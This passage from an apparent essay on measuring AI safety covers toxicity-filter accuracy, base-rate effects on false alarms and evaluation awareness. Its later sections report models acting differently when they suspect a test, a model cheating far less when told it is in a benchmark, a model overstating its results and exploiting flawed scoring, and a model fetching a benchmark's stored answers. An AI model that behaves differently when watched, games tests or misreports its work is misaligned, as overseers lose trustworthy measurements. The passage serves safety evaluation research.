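| Perspective, from Google | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on six earlier datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective was usually right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed 97% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT did worse than a filter that flags every prompt, which would have caught all the toxic ones with a precision of at least 7.1%.

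Training RoBERTa on real prompts from ToxicChat nearly doubled its recall compared with training on the six earlier datasets combined. This is the clearest evidence in safety research for a gap like the one between FEVER and users' claims. But part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' idea of what counts as toxic rather than the style of chatbot prompts, because the same four people labelled ToxicChat's training and test data.

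About a quarter of the toxic prompts were attempts to trick Vicuna into producing toxic text. OpenAI's tool flagged only 10.5% of these attempts. A test with only openly toxic prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

Lin and colleagues saved work by leaving out prompts that Perspective rated as clearly harmless and treating them as non-toxic. They also left these prompts out when they scored the filters, so any false alarms on them didn't count. The precision of some filters was therefore probably lower in real use than in the test. The filters are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the ones companies use today.

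More recent data suggest that toxic messages are a small share of traffic, but the estimates vary. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbot platforms, reports that 2.9% of users' messages were toxic, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, two earlier collections. Two automatic detectors gave substantially different results on the ShareChat messages, so the choice of detector can affect the estimate as much as the choice of platform.

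A detector that misses most toxic messages will also make them look rarer than they are:

measured share = true share × recall / precision

If Lin and colleagues had used OpenAI's 2023 tool instead of human annotators, they would have measured about 1% (7.1% × 11.7 / 84.3). Newer versions of the tool may be much better, but the ShareChat figure can't be corrected without knowing how much better.

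Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger. Many definitions of toxicity include swearing at a chatbot about a broken spreadsheet, which harms nobody. A request for help with a serious crime can be polite. Dangerous requests may also be much rarer than toxic messages.

### A good filter whose alarms are mostly false

When harmful requests are rare, a filter that does well on a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms when real people use it. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and lets 90% of harmless ones through. On a test with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

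Now suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless requests, which is 990 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. For the same filter:

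| Harmful share of requests | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 7.1% (the toxic share in ToxicChat) | 41% |
| 2.9% (the toxic share in ShareChat) | 21% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The filter's accuracy is 90% in every row. It is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests, so by the formula for the composition effect, the mix can't change its accuracy. But the mix greatly changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Accuracy is also a poor way to judge filters, because a filter that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate when 1% of requests are harmful.

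For half its alarms to be correct at that rate, the filter could flag only about 0.9% of harmless requests instead of 10%. If it flagged 1.5%, only 38% of its alarms would be correct. A balanced test with 500 harmless requests would barely show the difference between 0.9% and 1.5%, which is three requests.

How much this matters depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it refuses every flagged request, it turns away 990 harmless requests in 10,000 to stop 90 harmful ones. If an alarm only leads to a second check by a better model, false alarms do much less harm. A second filter that was just as accurate and made independent mistakes would reduce the false alarms to 99 and keep 81 of the correct ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be right. If both filters reacted to the same alarming words, their mistakes wouldn't be independent and the second check would help much less.

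### Why a safety test needn't match ordinary traffic

There is a good reason for safety tests to use prompts unlike most users' requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would probably contain nothing about biological weapons, yet a model that helped with one such request could do more harm than it would through thousands of ordinary mistakes. Testing a model on hundreds of severe cases is the only practical way to find out how it handles them.

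The number of harmless conversations needed to rule out a rare failure makes the same point. If testers check n random conversations and find no serious failure, then the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 100,000 conversations produces no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 3,000 serious failures a day.

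This reply justifies using an unrealistic proportion of dangerous requests in a test, but not requests that are themselves unrealistic. A refusal rate of, say, 98% on harmful test requests is useful only if people who intend harm ask in a similar way. ToxicChat is a reason to doubt that they do, since a quarter of its toxic prompts were disguised and most filters caught very few of the disguised ones. A developer can combine the failure rate from a severe test with the frequency of such requests in real traffic, but any difference in wording between the test requests and the real ones will still affect the result.

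### When a model suspects a test

An artificial scenario can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would cheat at its work when nobody seems to be watching, and invents a company, a task and an easy opportunity to cheat. If every document in the company concerns that opportunity, the model may infer that the scenario is a test. It might then behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes nobody will be hurt.

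The measured rate of bad behaviour is then an average of two rates:

measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u

Suppose a hypothetical model suspects a test in 40% of test runs, and misbehaves in 5% of those runs and 30% of the others. The measured rate of bad behaviour is 20%. In real use, where the model has less reason to be suspicious, the rate could be close to 30%. If suspicion instead made the model careless, the test would exaggerate the danger.

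Models do notice tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour. Ivanov reports that Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason.

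Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to measure how often it recognises one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, didn't always put its awareness into words. A model's wording can also change without much change in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that stated suspicion of being tested rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6, mostly because the newer model refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

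Researchers therefore also look for suspicion in a model's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great independence or discovering unethical information. Companies most want to know how a model will behave in these situations, which are also the hardest to make believable.

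### Mythos 5.2

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reports an audit in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript. Another model then scored, from 1 to 10, the evidence that Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness was connected to a specific choice Mythos 5.2 made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

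These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In the 43% of cases, the model may have chosen to ask a question, mention its suspicion or be a little more careful, so the figures don't show that it would behave badly in those cases if no one were testing it.

As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness reduces its confidence in its safety findings, but a reader can't tell by how much. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its recognising a test would not make the results less reliable.

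A small experiment suggests that this model doesn't always do so. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating on a task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In one condition, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour:

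| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the sentence, then the 34% averages runs with and without suspicion, and the rate when the model suspects nothing could be higher. The experiment covers only one environment, and few tests are so plainly labelled as tests. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

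The same author's wider results show how a test could mislead a developer choosing between models. Across a set of environments that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The difference may reflect Fable 5.2's better ability to spot traps rather than greater honesty. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a real flaw, and the author's impression is that it overstates its results and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5.

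A better-controlled study would run many pairs of scenarios that differ only in the details that make one look like a test. The average difference in the model's behaviour between the two versions would show how much those details affect it, an estimate the system card lacks.

### Revealing the test and revealing the answer

Evaluation awareness and annotation artifacts both result from the way people make tests, but only an annotation artifact reveals the answer. A model that learns to link "did not" with refuted claims gets FEVER labels right even if it doesn't recognise the benchmark. A model that recognises FEVER from signs of artificiality still has to work out whether each claim is true.

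Recognising the test matters more in a safety test because the model is often able to behave well, and the uncertainty is whether it will. If the model also predicts that testers will reward caution, recognising the test is enough to produce a good score.

Cues that give away the right response need a different remedy from models' ability to recognise a test. XSTest's pairs stop a model from succeeding by reacting to the word "kill", but a model could still recognise the pairs as XSTest. Even a natural set of conversations could contain cues to the right response. A claim-only classifier can detect those cues, but not whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

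Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then obtained the stored answers, so its score in those cases didn't measure how well it could search. Users' questions have no stored answer key, so a model couldn't do this in ordinary use.

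### Testing on recorded conversations

Testers can use real conversations when a model might recognise an artificial scenario as a test. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method it calls production evaluations. As in the safety tests for GPT-5.4, a new model rewrites the last reply in a recorded ChatGPT conversation, with the user's identifying details removed. Graders can check the new replies for deception or other misbehaviour. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* reports that OpenAI used the method on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 before their release.

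The new model receives a real user's request, with the vagueness and irrelevant detail that invented scenarios tend to lack, so there should be little to indicate that it is a test. The sample also reflects the ordinary mix of requests.

The method doesn't remove every clue that a conversation is a test. Removing names and addresses may make the conversation look slightly odd, and a model could learn to detect that. When the tester can't recreate a user's software tools, another model can use the record of the original session to imitate the tools' responses, but the imitations may contain mistakes that the tested model recognises.

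Recorded traffic is also a poor source of rare, severe cases, as the 3/n rule implies. It also can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models didn't have, such as managing a project for a week, because users don't ask a chatbot to do that until they have one that can.

After a model that could work for long periods misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused its deployment and turned the failures into new tests to try to cover some rare cases. OpenAI argues that a useful test should match both the kind of work a model does in deployment and how long that work lasts. It found that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

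FEVER has never had this kind of evidence, which compares progress on a test with progress in deployment. But OpenAI also added new monitoring and changed the model's training at about the same time, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement. A stronger check would be to publish the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour before a release, and the observed rate a few months later.
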